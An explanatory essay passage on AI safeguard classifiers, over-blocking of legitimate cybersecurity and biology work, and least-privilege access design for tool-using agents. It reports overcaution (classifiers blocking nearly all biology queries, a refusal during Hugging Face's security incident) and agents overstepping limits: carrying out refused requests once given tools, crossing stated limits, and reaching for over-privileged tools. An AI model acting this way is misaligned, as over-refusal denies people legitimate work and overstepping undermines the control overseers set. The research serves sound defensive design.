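According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's apps pass flagged cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8 and display a notice. Customers who build their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Organisations that do legitimate security work can apply to a verification programme for a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, and a similar programme exists for the life sciences. The newer Opus 5.5 is not yet available through the cybersecurity programme.

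The classifiers also check web pages, files and stored notes that the model reads. If the parcel planner ran on such a model, a report about a cyberattack on the port might trigger a classifier even though the dispatcher had asked only about late containers.

Anthropic gave up much useful work to avoid delaying Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike; developing a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. The classifier therefore had a safety margin, which caught requests that were very probably harmless. Improving it before launch would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about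 85 per cent in testing. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

These restrictions can affect some kinds of work much more than an average rate suggests. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* gives the company's estimate that fallbacks would occur in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. thezvi reports that on Frontier-Bench, a demanding software test, the classifiers' trigger rate was 42 per cent for Fable 5 and 5 per cent for Opus 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that independent testers of Fable 5 also found Opus 4.8 answering some of their science questions partway through a task. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so anyone who read only the answers would have attributed them to Fable 5.

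Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, met the problem during a security incident. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that an unnamed American model refused the company's requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, complained that "analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one" to such safeguards. thezvi, who understood the model to be Claude, blamed Hugging Face for not having applied for an exemption. That is a fair reply to a security team that can plan ahead, but it is less help to an organisation that discovers its need during an attack. A classifier on the parcel planner could fail in the same way, passing every routine question about routes but blocking messages about strikes and floods on the days when the dispatcher most needed help.

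Better classifiers can reduce this drawback, but more capable models can increase it again. Anthropic allowed the later Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but chose a wider safety margin for other cybersecurity requests because the model had become more capable.

### Giving a system only the access it needs

An agent may refuse a request in conversation and still carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested both settings on 2,304 prompts and found that models carried out up to 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. Written limits on an agent's actions are also unreliable when it cannot reach its goal within them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) estimated that eight models crossed the stated limits in between 13 and 66 per cent of such runs.

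Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The assistant needs two tools that can read that project, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach.

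*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends the rule beyond the choice of tools to each use of a tool, the details of that use, the data that comes back, and any work the agent passes on. The parcel planner could be allowed to use its e-mail tool only to write to drivers, and only when a route changes. A customer search could return an address without a telephone number. If the planner started a second program to forecast traffic, that program would receive road data but no customer records.

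These restrictions don't change the planner's goal or knowledge. A planner without the fuel account's password may still predict that a new contract would make deliveries more punctual, and have the skill to negotiate one, but it can't sign it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, makes the same point about passwords and access keys: an agent can't misuse one it doesn't have, however it reasons. The planner can still misuse the access it does have, for instance by sending every van to the wrong side of town, or ask a dispatcher to do what it can't.

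Noyan measured how much access a company could withhold, using 600 written tasks from an imaginary firm with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it required, out of 15. Limiting agents to what their department might need removed 27.9 per cent of the access, with riskier permissions counting for more. Adding a small classifier that predicted what each task needed removed 84.4 per cent. Under the department limit, the parcel planner would have everything a dispatcher ever uses, while with the classifier it would have only the addresses and traffic reports for tomorrow's routes.

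The classifier also removed at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of the test tasks, which would then fail or need a person to step in. A larger general-purpose model made this mistake in 11 per cent of tasks but granted more unnecessary access. Neither met Noyan's own standard for practical use, which required this rate to be below 10 per cent. The method also relies on the task description being trustworthy.

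### Whether useful agents need broad access

These errors support the main objection to least privilege, that a useful agent can't do its job with narrow access. An ordinary program has a fixed function, so its developer can list what access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can act as many different programs, depending on the request. The planner may need only maps in the morning but also the port's timetable by noon. If it has to ask permission for each addition, people may stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

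Agents often use broader access than their work requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six models chose a powerful tool too early in more than 30 per cent of cases, though Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Models did this more often when there were temporary faults. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

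Training a model to refuse harmful requests did little to correct this habit, and made it worse in one of the two models Yang and colleagues tested. Training on the choice of tools worked better. It reduced the rate for the small model Qwen3-8B from about 65 to 27 per cent and barely affected its scores in general knowledge and mathematics. Labelling each tool with its level of access also helped, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), but irrelevant labels in the same format did not. These measures depend on the model's cooperation, so they can supplement enforced limits but not replace them.

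Designers can also expand or reduce a model's access as its work requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting permissions for the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for any increase. Parkinson and colleagues propose a detailed version, which they have not yet tested. An agent starts with little access and can gain more for short periods, up to a maximum that its owner has set. Each temporary increase uses part of a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see how much each option would use before choosing.

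Certain combinations are forbidden outright. An agent may not combine material from untrusted outsiders, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. The price of further access rises as the agent approaches that combination, through the multiplier

s = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination it would hold. With one of the three elements the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price. An element continues to count after the access ends, because the agent may remember what it read.

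Under this scheme, a planner that had read the council's e-mails and the customers' addresses could not send e-mails in the same session. It could draft a message about the closed road, but the dispatcher would have to send it.
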